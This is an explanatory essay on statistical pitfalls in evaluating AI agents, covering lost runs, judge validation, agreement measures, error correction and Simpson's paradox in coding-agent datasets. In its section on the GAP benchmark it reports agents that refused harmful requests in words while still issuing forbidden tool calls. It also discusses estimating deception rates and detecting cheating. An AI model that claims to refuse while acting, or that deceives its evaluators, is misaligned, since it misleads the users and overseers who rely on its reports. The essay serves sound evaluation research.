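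Adeniji and colleagues report their lost runs in enough detail to show how much these can affect a measured success rate. Server errors ended 340 of the 1,000 runs by Mistral-Large-3. The harness required the model to call a tool in its first turn, but in 322 of these runs the model replied in prose and the server returned an error. Of the 660 runs that finished, 574 were correct, which is 87.0% of the finished runs but 57.4% of all 1,000.

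The model gpt-oss-20b had a similar problem in the chemistry task. When it issued several lookups at once, the server often failed to parse them as tool calls and returned them as plain text, which ended the run. This happened 359 times over three passes through the 280 questions. In the pass without deliberate faults, the model's accuracy was 52% with these runs counted as wrong and 97% with them excluded. The published percentages imply that 149 runs finished and 145 of them were correct.

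For nemotron-3-ultra, the losses came from limits and missing answers. It hit the step limit in 79 runs and stopped without an answer in another 49. It was correct in 83.1% of all its runs and in 95.3% of those that produced an answer. (The main results table lists only 79 censored runs for this model, but by its own definition the figure should be 128.)

The first percentage for nemotron-3-ultra measures how often the model solves a problem within 50 steps, and the second measures how often its answers are right when it gives one. Neither measures how often it would succeed with more steps. In the separate test of different limits, 13 of 90 runs ended without an answer under a limit of 50 steps, and 9 of 90 still did under a limit of 150. Even with no limit, many of the censored runs would probably never have reached an answer.

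### Worst-case bounds

Readers can work out how much the missing outcomes could matter without knowing why they are missing. If a study started *N* runs, observed *c* successes and has no outcome for *m* runs, the success rate over all runs must lie between

*c* / *N* and (*c* + *m*) / *N*

The lower bound is the success rate if every missing run had failed, and the upper bound is the rate if every one had succeeded. For Mistral-Large-3, the bounds are 574 / 1,000 = 57.4% and (574 + 340) / 1,000 = 91.4%.

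| Model and task | Started | No outcome | Correct | Lower bound | Missing runs dropped | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3, arithmetic | 1,000 | 340 | 574 | 57.4% | 87.0% | 91.4% |
| nemotron-3-ultra, arithmetic | 1,000 | 128 | 831 | 83.1% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, chemistry without faults | 280 | 131 | 145 | 51.8% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of runs without an outcome, which is 34 percentage points for Mistral-Large-3. A confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty. The published 95% interval for the model's accuracy, 84.2% to 89.3%, covers only the chance variation among the runs that finished.

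Wide bounds can still settle some questions. Gemma-4-31B scored 94.5% on the same arithmetic problems, which is above the upper bound for Mistral-Large-3, so it would have scored higher even if all 340 of Mistral-Large-3's lost runs had succeeded. Llama-3.1-70B scored 69.9%, which is inside the bounds, and Mistral-Large-3 would score lower only if fewer than 37% of its lost runs would have succeeded. That seems unlikely, since it got 87% of the others right, but ruling it out is an assumption that the paper should state.

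Agentless would also keep its lead over SWE-agent in the worst case. If SWE-agent had solved all 50 of its missing problems and Agentless none of its 4, the gap would shrink to 5.6 points. In the opposite case, it would grow to 16.4 points.

### When can researchers drop lost runs?

Dropping lost runs is defensible when the loss cannot depend on the behaviour that the study measures. The error that dropping introduces is

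share of runs lost × (success rate of finished runs − success rate the lost runs would have had)

The error is small if a study loses few runs, or if the lost runs would have turned out like the rest. If the 34% of Mistral-Large-3 runs that were lost would have succeeded 77% of the time, instead of 87% like the rest, the published accuracy would be too high by 0.34 × 10 = 3.4 points.

The same lost runs can bias one finding but not another. Adeniji and colleagues studied how much a fault in the first calculator call reduces accuracy. Of the 340 errors, 319 happened before the calculator had returned anything. The harness assigned faults at random, so those 319 can't have depended on whether the first result was wrong. Dropping those runs leaves a fair comparison between runs with and without a fault.

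The other 21 errors happened later and could have depended on the fault. The published percentages imply that 69 of the 91 finished runs with a fault in the first call were correct, compared with 505 of the 569 without one, a difference of 12.9 points. Including the 21 lost runs, the difference could be as small as 8.4 points or as large as 27.1. The fault therefore reduced accuracy in this sample whatever happened in those runs, although chance variation adds to the uncertainty.

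Dropping the unfinished runs is harder to justify if the finding is the model's overall accuracy. The model triggered most of the errors by replying in prose, and it may have done so more often on problems that looked easy enough to solve without a calculator, or on problems that confused it. In either case, the 660 finished runs would not represent all 1,000.

The runs lost by gpt-oss-20b matter even more, because the losses depended on how many lookups the model requested at once. Of the 253 chemistry questions that the researchers generated, 196 need more than one lookup. The server therefore probably removed more of the complex questions than the simple ones. This could explain why gpt-oss-20b scored highest in the passes with deliberate faults. It was correct in 73.3% of the runs that finished, while the other four models scored between 65.5% and 68.6%. Simple questions need fewer lookups,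 so the faults had fewer chances to cause a wrong answer. Only 59% of this model's runs finished, and the worst-case bounds on its score, roughly 43% and 84%, are too wide to show whether it handled faults better or worse than the others.

### Do infrastructure failures say anything about the agent?

Infrastructure failures should count towards a score if the finding is about the whole system, but not if it is about the model alone. If the server caused almost half of the runs to fail, a score of 52% would badly misrepresent gpt-oss-20b's ability as a chemistry agent, but it would describe quite well what somebody using that model on that server would experience.

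Infrastructure failures can also depend on what the agent does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, with six different allowances of memory and computing power. With the strictest limits, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. With no limits, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

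The effect of the errors depended on the allowance. Tripling the strictest allowance reduced errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise. Anthropic concludes that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. If so, dropping them would inflate the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of all its runs, and another 5.8% crash but would have failed anyway. Dropping the crashed runs raises its score to 50 / 94.2 = 53.1%. Counting them as failures gives the correct 50%, even though the cause of the crashes was technical.

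Removing the limits altogether reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. The extra memory let agents use methods they could not use before. In one statistics task, some models began by installing large software packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. All had the same memory limit, so whether a run crashed depended on the agent's strategy.

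Better infrastructure removes some of these errors, but those that remain may be more informative about the agent. Terminal-Bench recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, using Anthropic's method, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and replies that exceeded the length limit.

A refusal is something the agent did, but software can record it as a technical error. By default, Inspect scores runs with refusals the same way as other runs. One setting turns refusals into errors, and if the user also configures Inspect to tolerate errors, it leaves those runs unscored. An agent that refused half its tasks and solved the other half would then score 100%.

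## Where does each metric come from, and how accurate is it?

After researchers decide which runs to count, they label them, for example as "refused", "safe" or "checked its work". Readers who see only the final percentage can't tell what the labelling method looked for or how often it was wrong. A study should therefore state how the researchers produced each metric, how they tested it and what they changed along the way.

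### What a provenance record contains

The table below gives the entries of a provenance record, with the propagation detector from the calculator experiment as an example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour claimed | The agent used a wrong value that a tool returned |
| Instrument | A fixed rule that searches the next 30 steps for the wrong value and the true one |
| Judge model and prompt | None |
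| Part of the log read | Later tool inputs, the agent's visible text and the final answer |
| When it applies | Only to tool calls with a deliberate fault; "inconclusive" if neither value turns up |
| Validation | Agreed with a reviewer on 19 of 19 runs that had informed its revision, and with two blind raters on 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 random runs |
| Known faults | Cannot detect anything in reasoning that the provider withholds |
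| Version and changes | Second version, revised after the pilot |

If a model acts as judge, the record needs to include the exact model and prompt. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to validate the whole set-up again whenever they change the judge, because models respond differently to the same instructions. Even their own worked example is inconsistent about such details. They name GPT-5 as the judge in their refusal scanner, but in the next sentence they attribute the scanner's accuracy to Sonnet 4. They also say they validated the scanner on 25% of their dataset, but the 400 runs they report would be 32% of its 1,247 logs.

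Some questions need more context than others, so it matters which part of the log the instrument reads. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that a judge can't tell whether an agent cheated without the full instructions the agent received. These may be spread over the benchmark, the harness and the model provider's own prompt. They recommend also logging the grader's input, rubric and decision.

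Two proposed formats cover different parts of this record. The rollout cards of Masters and colleagues list each reporting rule with its version, settings and inputs, and a "drops manifest" of everything the rule ignored. For example, the manifest for a rule that computes a success rate from each run's final status would include how long the actions took. Their software can compile part of the manifest automatically by recording which fields a scoring script opens. But the card does not require an entry for the rule's accuracy.

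Adeniji and colleagues instead store information with each label: the evidence for it, whether the detector's question applied to the run, whether the run was cut off, any known risks and any human correction. They keep the correction beside the automatic label rather than overwriting it, so readers can calculate how often the two differ.

### Different rules give the same outputs different scores

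The effect of an instrument is hard to isolate by comparing published scores, because studies usually differ in other ways too. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on a multiple-choice knowledge test under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another, but the programs also worded their prompts differently, so the model may have given different answers.

Masters and colleagues avoided this problem by taking outputs that others had already published and scoring them again under different rules. Besides the comparison of two coding harnesses, they re-graded five benchmarks:

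| Benchmark | Task | What they varied | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | Scoring program or answer extraction | 0.6 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | Scoring program or answer extraction | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | Fixed rules or a model as judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Customer service with tools | Final database or list of tool calls | 16.9 |
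| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | Definition of a pass | 20.9 |

The τ-bench result is the most worrying, because the choice of grader reverses the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state, while others compare the agent's tool calls with an expected list. An agent that cancels the right booking by an unexpected route could pass the first check and fail the second. The database check suits a claim that customers got what they needed, and the tool-call comparison suits a claim that the agent followed a procedure. If a paper reports only "success on τ-bench", readers can't tell which claim the result supports.

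The gap on MLE-Bench is larger but less surprising, because winning a gold medal is harder than beating the median competitor. The agents' submissions pass 34.2% of the time if a pass means beating the median competitor, and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. The difference misleads readers only if a paper calls either figure "the pass rate" without defining a pass.

The four graders disagreed about 274 of 5,064 BrowseComp answers (5.4%). In 26 of these cases, the model judge misgraded an answer that matched the key exactly. A simple text comparison before calling the judge would have prevented those errors.

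Masters and colleagues conclude that scores depend more on the reporting rule as evaluations become more complex. Their data fit this pattern, but they varied something different on almost every benchmark, and a stricter definition of a pass would lower scores on a simple test too. They could also only use benchmarks with published outputs that at least two existing rules could score, so these five don't show how much scores typically differ between rules.

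### Refusing in words while making the forbidden call

An instrument's rule can be applied correctly and still miss the behaviour if it is applied to the wrong part of the log. GAP, a benchmark by Cartagena and Teixeira, gives agents harmful requests and tools that could carry them out. Its published data contain separate safety labels for the agent's text and its tool calls.

Masters and colleagues found that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call. In 997 of the 1,002, the agent refused the request in words. None of the 1,002 texts contained forbidden content, so checking only the text would have missed all of these cases.

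The 20.6% is calculated only among responses with safe text, so it isn't the share of all responses with a forbidden call. It's also a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where most requests aren't harmful. The data don't include the full environment behind the tools, so they can't show what the calls would have done.

Masters and colleagues say the original benchmark did not report this analysis. That seems doubtful, because Cartagena and Teixeira's paper is subtitled "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety in LLM agents" and their data include a field called "gap". The reanalysis is still a useful check on their finding, and it was possible only because Cartagena and Teixeira had published both labels.

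### A revised detector changes old results

Researchers often improve an instrument partway through a study. In the pilot of the calculator experiment, the propagation detector could not classify what happened after 56 of the 155 faults in runs by nemotron-3-ultra. Adeniji and colleagues read some of the logs and found several gaps in the detector's rule. If the calculator returned a wrong result for 2 × 3, for instance, and the agent later requested 2 × 3 + 4, the detector did not count this as recalculating the product. It also missed values the agent restated in its text. In one run it parsed "200-142-16" as the numbers 200, −142 and −16, so it missed the agent's reuse of a wrong value of 142.

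They fixed these gaps and applied the new version to the same logs. The number of undecidable faults fell from 56 to 6 out of 155 for nemotron-3-ultra, and from 12 to 2 out of 17 for gpt-oss-20b. The agents' accuracy and the total number of faults stayed the same because they did not rerun the agents.

The revision affects any rate that excludes undecidable faults. For nemotron-3-ultra, the denominator of such a rate grew from 99 faults to 149. Anyone comparing one model's results from the old detector with another's from the new one could easily mistake the effect of the revision for a difference between the models. Adeniji and colleagues kept the pilot table as a record of the old version and used only the new detector in the main experiment, where 1% to 11% of faults remained undecidable, depending on the model.

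Even a parser that only extracts final answers needs a version number. In the chemistry task, Llama-3.1-70B left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 runs, but 17 of these contained the correct value in ordinary prose. The published score counts all 25 as unanswered. A parser that could also extract answers from prose would raise the model's measured accuracy by 2 percentage points.

### How to validate an instrument

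Dubois et al. and Kirgis et al. have each written a guide to log analysis, and they give largely the same advice on validation. Researchers should write a rubric, improve it on one set of logs, apply it to another set, and compare the resulting labels with those of human raters who haven't seen them.

Researchers should first decide which errors would do the most damage. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for coding agents that delete a database. Such deletions are rare, so people can check every alarm by hand, and the instrument should above all avoid missing cases. If the aim is instead to estimate how a common behaviour relates to success, both false alarms and missed cases can bias the result.

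A rubric is a written procedure for assigning a label. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a broad question, reading logs to find the confusing cases, and turning the question into a set of conditions. For example, they wanted to know which failures on τ-bench were the fault of the task rather than the agent. Their rubric counts a failed run only if the agent followed the written policy, did what the user could reasonably expect, and failed because of a flaw in the task, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy. If any condition isn't met, the judge stops and records no match.

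Dubois and colleagues recommend putting all definitions and examples in the rubric and using the prompt only to explain how to apply it, so that human raters can work from the same text as the model judge. They also recommend asking the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a label and to cite passages from the log, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in it.

The validation sample has to include runs the instrument did not flag, or it can't reveal missed cases. Researchers usually oversample flagged runs because the behaviour is rare, and then have to correct for this when they calculate accuracy. Adeniji and colleagues did so for their flag for silent overrides, where an agent replaces a wrong value without saying so or rerunning the tool. They sampled 30 of the 1,020 flagged faults and 30 of the 2,148 other decidable faults.

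The flag caught only about 50% of silent overrides in the full data. This estimate uses the faults on which one rater gave clear answers. The rater found silent overrides in 20 of 23 flagged faults and 10 of 24 unflagged ones. Applying those rates to the full data gives 1,020 × 20/23 ≈ 887 overrides with a flag and 2,148 × 10/24 = 895 without one. Within the sample, the flag caught 20 of 30 overrides, or 67%. That figure is higher because the sample has nearly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged faults, while unflagged faults are about twice as common in the full data.

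Researchers should hold back the validation sample until they have finished revising the rubric. Otherwise they may fix the errors in that sample and overestimate how well the instrument works on other logs. This could explain why the propagation detector had perfect agreement on 19 runs but agreed on 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 random ones, though the samples are too small to be sure.

The guides don't fully follow this advice themselves. Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal scanner assigned the correct category, out of four, in 99.0% of cases. A single researcher supplied the reference labels, a choice they justify by calling refusals relatively objective. They also widened one category after reviewing the validation results, then checked the new version against the same validation set.

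Kirgis and colleagues used two models to look for faulty tasks and then checked every task by hand, so their human labels were not blind. The researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25. Its precision (the share of flagged tasks that were faulty) was 23/35 = 66%, and its recall (the share of faulty tasks that it flagged) was 23/25 = 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 73% and a recall of 96%. Relying on GPT-5 alone would have put the share of faulty tasks at 70%, compared with the researchers' 50%.

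Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that using a model judge only replaces one evaluation problem with another, since someone must then evaluate the judge. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is plausible, but their figures show that a capable judge with a detailed rubric can still raise many false alarms. A judge with high recall and modest precision works well for finding logs that people should read, but less well for estimating the percentage of logs that contain a behaviour.

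### When 83% agreement means little

The verification detector in the calculator experiment, which looks for repeated calculations, shows why a single agreement rate isn't enough. One of the researchers reviewed 90 of the 180 pilot runs, and 81 had a verification label that could be compared. The published counts imply this table:

| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
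| Detector: checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: not checked | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

The detector and the reviewer agree on 4 + 63 = 67 runs, or 83%. But only 4 of the detector's 16 positive labels are right. A detector that labelled every run "not checked" would agree with the reviewer on 75 runs, or 93%, without finding any of the positive runs.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce:

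κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be positive in 16/81 × 6/81 = 1.5% of runs and both negative in 65/81 × 75/81 = 74.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 75.8%, and kappa is (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Similar agreement rates can correspond to very different kappas. A team at Amazon had independently looked for faulty tasks in τ-bench, and its judgements matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of 50 tasks (82%). Both teams considered about half of the tasks faulty, so chance agreement was only 50% and kappa was 0.64.

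Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common the behaviour is. The verification detector found 4 of the 6 real checks, a sensitivity (or recall) of 67%. It correctly cleared 63 of the 75 runs without a check, a specificity of 84%. If half of the runs had contained a check, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced a kappa of about 0.51. Studies should therefore publish the four counts so that readers can calculate all of these measures.

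All 12 false alarms arose because the detector treats any repeated calculation as a check, including when an agent is stuck in a loop. The detector missed 2 cases because the agent explained that a result was wrong but did not run the calculation again.

The 83% figure could be too low, because the reviewer chose runs partly by the detectors' labels, which probably led to more difficult cases than a random sample would contain. It could instead be too high, because the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of the 90 runs, confirmed all of them in one step. The detector and the reviewer agree on exactly 67 runs, so every agreement seems to have come from such a confirmation. The reviewer apparently answered the verification question separately only to overrule the detector.

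### Human raters disagree too

Adeniji and colleagues then asked two other people to label 40 randomly chosen pilot runs without seeing any automatic labels, which removed both problems with the first review. Not every run contained a fault, so the raters answered the recovery question for fewer than 40 runs.

| Comparison | Did the agent verify? | Did it recover from a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and detector | 31 of 40, κ = 0.28 | 17 of 20, κ = 0.32 |
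| Rater 2 and detector | 27 of 40, κ = −0.18 | 17 of 18, κ = 0.64 |
| Rater 1 and rater 2 | 30 of 40, κ = 0.29 | 20 of 20, κ = 1.00 |

The raters agreed with each other about verification no better than the detector had agreed with the first reviewer. They agreed on every run about whether the agent had recovered and whether its final answer was correct, so they weren't simply careless. They seem to have understood the word "verify" differently.

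This undermines the idea that human labels are a "ground truth" for verification. The detector is slightly informative if rater 1 is right and worse than chance if rater 2 is right, although with only 40 runs the worse-than-chance result could be an accident. A majority vote among more raters would give a single answer for each run, but it would still mix several definitions.

It is better to ask narrower questions. For the sample of 60 faults, the same raters agreed in 32 of 35 cases about which value the agent had carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 cases about whether this was a silent override (κ = 0.17). Most of the flag's apparent misses came from a disagreement about the definition. Rater 1 identified 10 overrides that the flag missed, but in 8 of them the agent had repeated the same calculation, which the written definition excludes. Without those 8, the flag's estimated recall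 for this rater rises from 50% to 83%.

A study could split "Did the agent verify?" in the same way, into whether the agent repeated the calculation, whether it reached the value by a different calculation, and whether it said the tool was wrong. A fixed rule can answer the first question almost perfectly. The study could then report "repeated a calculation in 6% of runs", which is less interesting than "verified its work in 6% of runs" but has a clear meaning.

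### Correcting a rate for known errors

If researchers know how often an instrument errs, they can correct the rate it produces. The instrument's positive labels consist of true cases that it caught and other cases that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

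true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags deception in 10% of runs. The corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.65 = 7.7%. In 1,000 runs, about 77 would be deceptive, and the judge would correctly flag 54 of them and wrongly flag 46 of the other 923.

With a specificity of 0.90, the corrected rate is zero, because the judge would raise 100 false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, which accounts for the entire 10%. For rare behaviours, specificity matters more than sensitivity because the judge could raise a false alarm on almost every run. Raising the sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 in the first example would only lower the corrected rate from 7.7% to 5.9%.

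Researchers therefore need a precise estimate of specificity, which takes many human labels. If they checked 100 honest runs and the judge cleared 95, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would run from about 0.89 to 0.98, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 12%. If the judge cleared 950 of 1,000 honest runs, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to about 5.5% to 9.4%. Neither range includes the uncertainty in the sensitivity or in the observed 10%, so the full ranges are wider.

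### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the human labels are correct. If raters disagree about what counts as the behaviour, each rater's labels give a different sensitivity and specificity, and therefore a different corrected rate. The denominator must also be positive. A negative kappa, such as the one between rater 2 and the verification detector, means that sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1. The formula is useless in that case because the instrument flags a larger share of runs without the behaviour than of runs with it.

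The formula also assumes that the instrument makes errors as often in the runs under study as in the validation sample. The verification detector clearly violates this assumption. A specificity of 84% means it wrongly flags 16% of runs without a check, so it should flag at least some runs by every model. But in the main experiment it flagged none of the 1,000 runs by Llama-3.1-70B. The formula would give that model a verification rate of −32%, and would give negative rates for four of the other seven models.

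No single pair of error rates can describe the detector for all of these models, because its false alarms come from repeated calculations. Llama-3.1-70B never repeated a calculation, whereas nemotron-3-ultra often got stuck in loops. The reviewer disagreed with the detector on 10 of the 17 reviewed runs by nemotron-3-ultra and on none of the 40 by three other models.

Unequal errors can also create differences where none exist. Suppose two models never deceive anyone, but a judge has a specificity of 0.98 for one and 0.93 for the other. The measured deception rates will be 2% and 7%. This could easily happen, as Dubois and colleagues note that judges can favour longer answers and answers from models similar to themselves. If the errors are the same for both models, however, the uncorrected rates understate the difference. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, a true difference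 of 10 points is measured as 6.5.

Researchers can estimate separate error rates for each model if they have enough human labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend analysing human and automatic grades together in one statistical model to estimate biases such as a preference for longer answers. Some of them helped develop this approach in *Skewed Score* (2025), a framework for assessing model judges. The joint analysis makes better use of limited labels than separate estimates would, but it still depends on the human grades.

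When an instrument flags only a few runs, it may be easier for people to read every flagged run. This removes the false alarms, so researchers no longer need to know the specificity. In the example above, reading the 100 flagged runs would leave 54 confirmed cases, or 5.4% of all runs, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.70 again gives 7.7%. The main remaining uncertainty is the sensitivity, and researchers still have to read some unflagged runs to estimate it.

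## Why should results be broken down by group?

A total can point the wrong way even when a study counts every run and labels each one correctly. If two agents worked on different mixtures of tasks, their totals may reflect the mixtures more than the agents. Suppose each agent attempts 1,000 tasks:

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
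| Agent B | 765 of 900 (85%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 795 of 1,000 (79.5%) |

Agent A does better on both easy and hard tasks, but agent B's total is 34.5 points higher because 90% of B's tasks were easy and 90% of A's were hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Difficulty is a confounder because it is related both to which agent got a task and to whether the agent solved it.

### Scoring both agents on the same mixture

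Standardisation removes the effect of the mixture by giving each group the same weight for both agents:

standardised rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the chosen mixture × agent's success rate in that group)

On a set of tasks that is half easy and half hard, A would score an estimated 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65%, and B would score an estimated 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 30 = 57.5%. A never attempted such a set, so its estimate depends on the tasks within each group being comparable. If B's 100 hard tasks were harder than A's 900, the standardised figures would still be unfair to B.

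The researcher chooses the mixture of tasks. If 80% of the tasks were easy, A would score 80% and the other agent 74%. A leads under any mixture because it leads in both groups. If each agent led in one group, the overall leader would depend on the mixture. Readers therefore need the rate for each group so they can weight the groups to match their own work.

### A reversal among coding agents

AIDev is a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, used 33,596 of them to study whether human involvement helps. Their sign of involvement was a "Co-Authored-By" trailer, a line that credits an additional author, usually a person. Projects merged (accepted) 53.8% of the pull requests with a trailer and 79.8% of those without one, so human involvement seemed to do harm.

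| Agent | Share of dataset | Had a trailer | Merged with trailer | Merged without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Pull requests with a trailer were merged more often for four of the five agents, although the differences for Cursor and Claude Code could be due to chance. Codex had a high merge rate and rarely used the trailer. It supplied about 94% of the pull requests without one, so the original comparison was mostly between Codex and the other agents. Weighting both groups to match the dataset's mix of agents gives merge rates of 69.6% with a trailer and 61.2% without. This comparison is still fragile, because about 260 Codex pull requests carry 65% of the weight in the with-trailer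 rate.

Breaking the results down by agent did not settle the question either. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, the difference for Devin fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. For Copilot, it was still 36.2 points, but more than half of Copilot's pull requests without a trailer were unfinished drafts, most of them with a single commit (a saved set of changes). Among Copilot pull requests with several commits, the difference fell to 4.8 points. Only 38 of those lacked a trailer, so the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 22 points.

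A follow-up study, *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), covers 71,677 pull requests by six agents. Pull requests with a co-author trailer did 21.8 points worse overall, but 23.7 points better once the researchers removed Codex. The second figure still combines five agents whose own differences range from −10.6 to +41.9 points, so it isn't the true effect of co-authorship. When the researchers adjusted for agent, task type, size and the repository's earlier activity, the estimates lay between −1.3 and +1.7 points, and all their intervals included zero.

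### Acceptance by agent and task type

Other researchers have broken down AIDev by type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. It also found that Codex did better than Devin overall but worse on tests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used a larger part of the same dataset, in which Codex was far ahead on tests too.

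| Acceptance rate | Codex, filtered data | Devin, filtered data | Codex, full data | Devin, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 59.6% | 64.7% | 84% | 50% |
| Bug fixes | 83.0% | 45.6% | 82% | 43% |
| All tasks | 77.9% | 61.6% | 83% | 54% |

The disagreement probably comes from how Pinna and colleagues filtered the data. They kept a pull request only if it was closed, came from a project with a permissive licence, and had a review or comment from somebody other than its creator. This left 47% of Devin's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's. Rahman and colleagues report that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments at all. If a maintainer looks at a change, likes it and merges it without leaving a review or comment, the filter removes a success. The filter was meant to ensure that somebody had evaluated each change, but it selects cases partly by how reviewers reacted.

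In the full data, the mixture of tasks also does not explain Codex's lead over Devin. If Codex had handled Devin's mixture of tasks at its own acceptance rate for each type, its overall acceptance rate would still be 83%. The lead could instead come from differences between repositories or users, which neither study controls for. Differences in when the agents were active seem to explain only part of it. When Pinna and colleagues limited their filtered data to the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active, Codex still led Devin by 79.9% to 68.0%.

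Task type also matters less than Pinna and colleagues suggest. They call it a dominant factor because acceptance rates differ by 29 points between the best and worst task types, but in the full data, the best and worst agents differ by at least 31 points within every task type.

Small groups can strongly affect an average that weights all groups equally. Rahman and colleagues average each agent's acceptance rates this way across task types, so Claude Code's 3 performance improvements count as much as its 250 new features. By this measure, Claude Code (66%) and Cursor (67%) are almost tied. When task types are weighted by the number of pull requests each agent submitted, the rates are 59% and 65%.

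### One calculator, two tasks

In the experiment with faulty tools, Adeniji and colleagues gave five models the same calculator for arithmetic and for chemistry. They counted how often a model used a wrong result, leaving out faults where they could not tell from the log whether the model had used the result.

| Model | Used a wrong result, arithmetic | Used a wrong result, chemistry |
|---|---|---|
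| gpt-oss-120b | 31 of 387 (8%) | 62 of 62 (100%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16 of 602 (3%) | 42 of 58 (72%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 of 159 (63%) | 40 of 53 (75%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23 of 237 (10%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 of 317 (4%) | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| All five | 184 of 1,702 (10.8%) | 164 of 260 (63.1%) |

A single rate for both tasks would hide the main finding that every model relied on the faulty calculator more often in chemistry. The overall rates for the two tasks somewhat exaggerate the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B, which often used wrong results in both tasks, supplied 9% of the arithmetic cases but 20% of the chemistry cases. Weighting each model equally gives rates of 17.5% and 58.7%, which reduces the difference from 52 points to 41.

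The researchers attribute the difference to whether a model can redo the calculation on its own. They claim only "the direction rather than the size of the effect", because the tasks differ in other ways too. The arithmetic mostly uses small whole numbers, while the chemistry uses long decimals, and the harness altered the two kinds of number differently. An arithmetic task with long decimals and the same kind of fault as the chemistry task would test their explanation more cleanly.

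Results also differ between tools within the chemistry task. Models used a wrong value from the retrieval tool in 681 of 702 cases (97%), compared with 63% for the calculator. Adeniji and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately, for each tool and task, how often a model checks its tools, instead of treating that rate as a fixed trait of the model.

### Do longer runs fail more often?

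Masters and colleagues reanalysed 908 published logs of COPRA, a system that searches for formal proofs of olympiad-style mathematics problems. All 44 attempts that took one step succeeded, but only 74 of the other 864 did. The success rate was 27.4% for attempts of two or three steps and 7.6% for those of four to seven. In a statistical model, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by 0.62.

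Masters and colleagues describe the result as an association between longer searches and failure, not as evidence that longer searches cause failure. An easy theorem may need only one or two steps, while a hard one takes many and often goes unproved anyway. The outcome also affects the length, because a search can stop once it finds a proof, whereas an attempt that fails at the first step usually continues and is counted with the longer searches. The result therefore doesn't show that a shorter limit would produce more proofs.

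Accounting for task difficulty can reverse a finding, as research on coding agents shows. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, also found that failed runs were longer for each of 19 agents on 500 coding tasks. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. This comparison used the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

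Comparing runs on the same task removes differences in difficulty but introduces differences between agents. Stronger agents may take more steps, for example to test their work, and also solve more tasks. Neither this comparison nor one across different tasks shows what would happen if the same agent worked longer on the same task.

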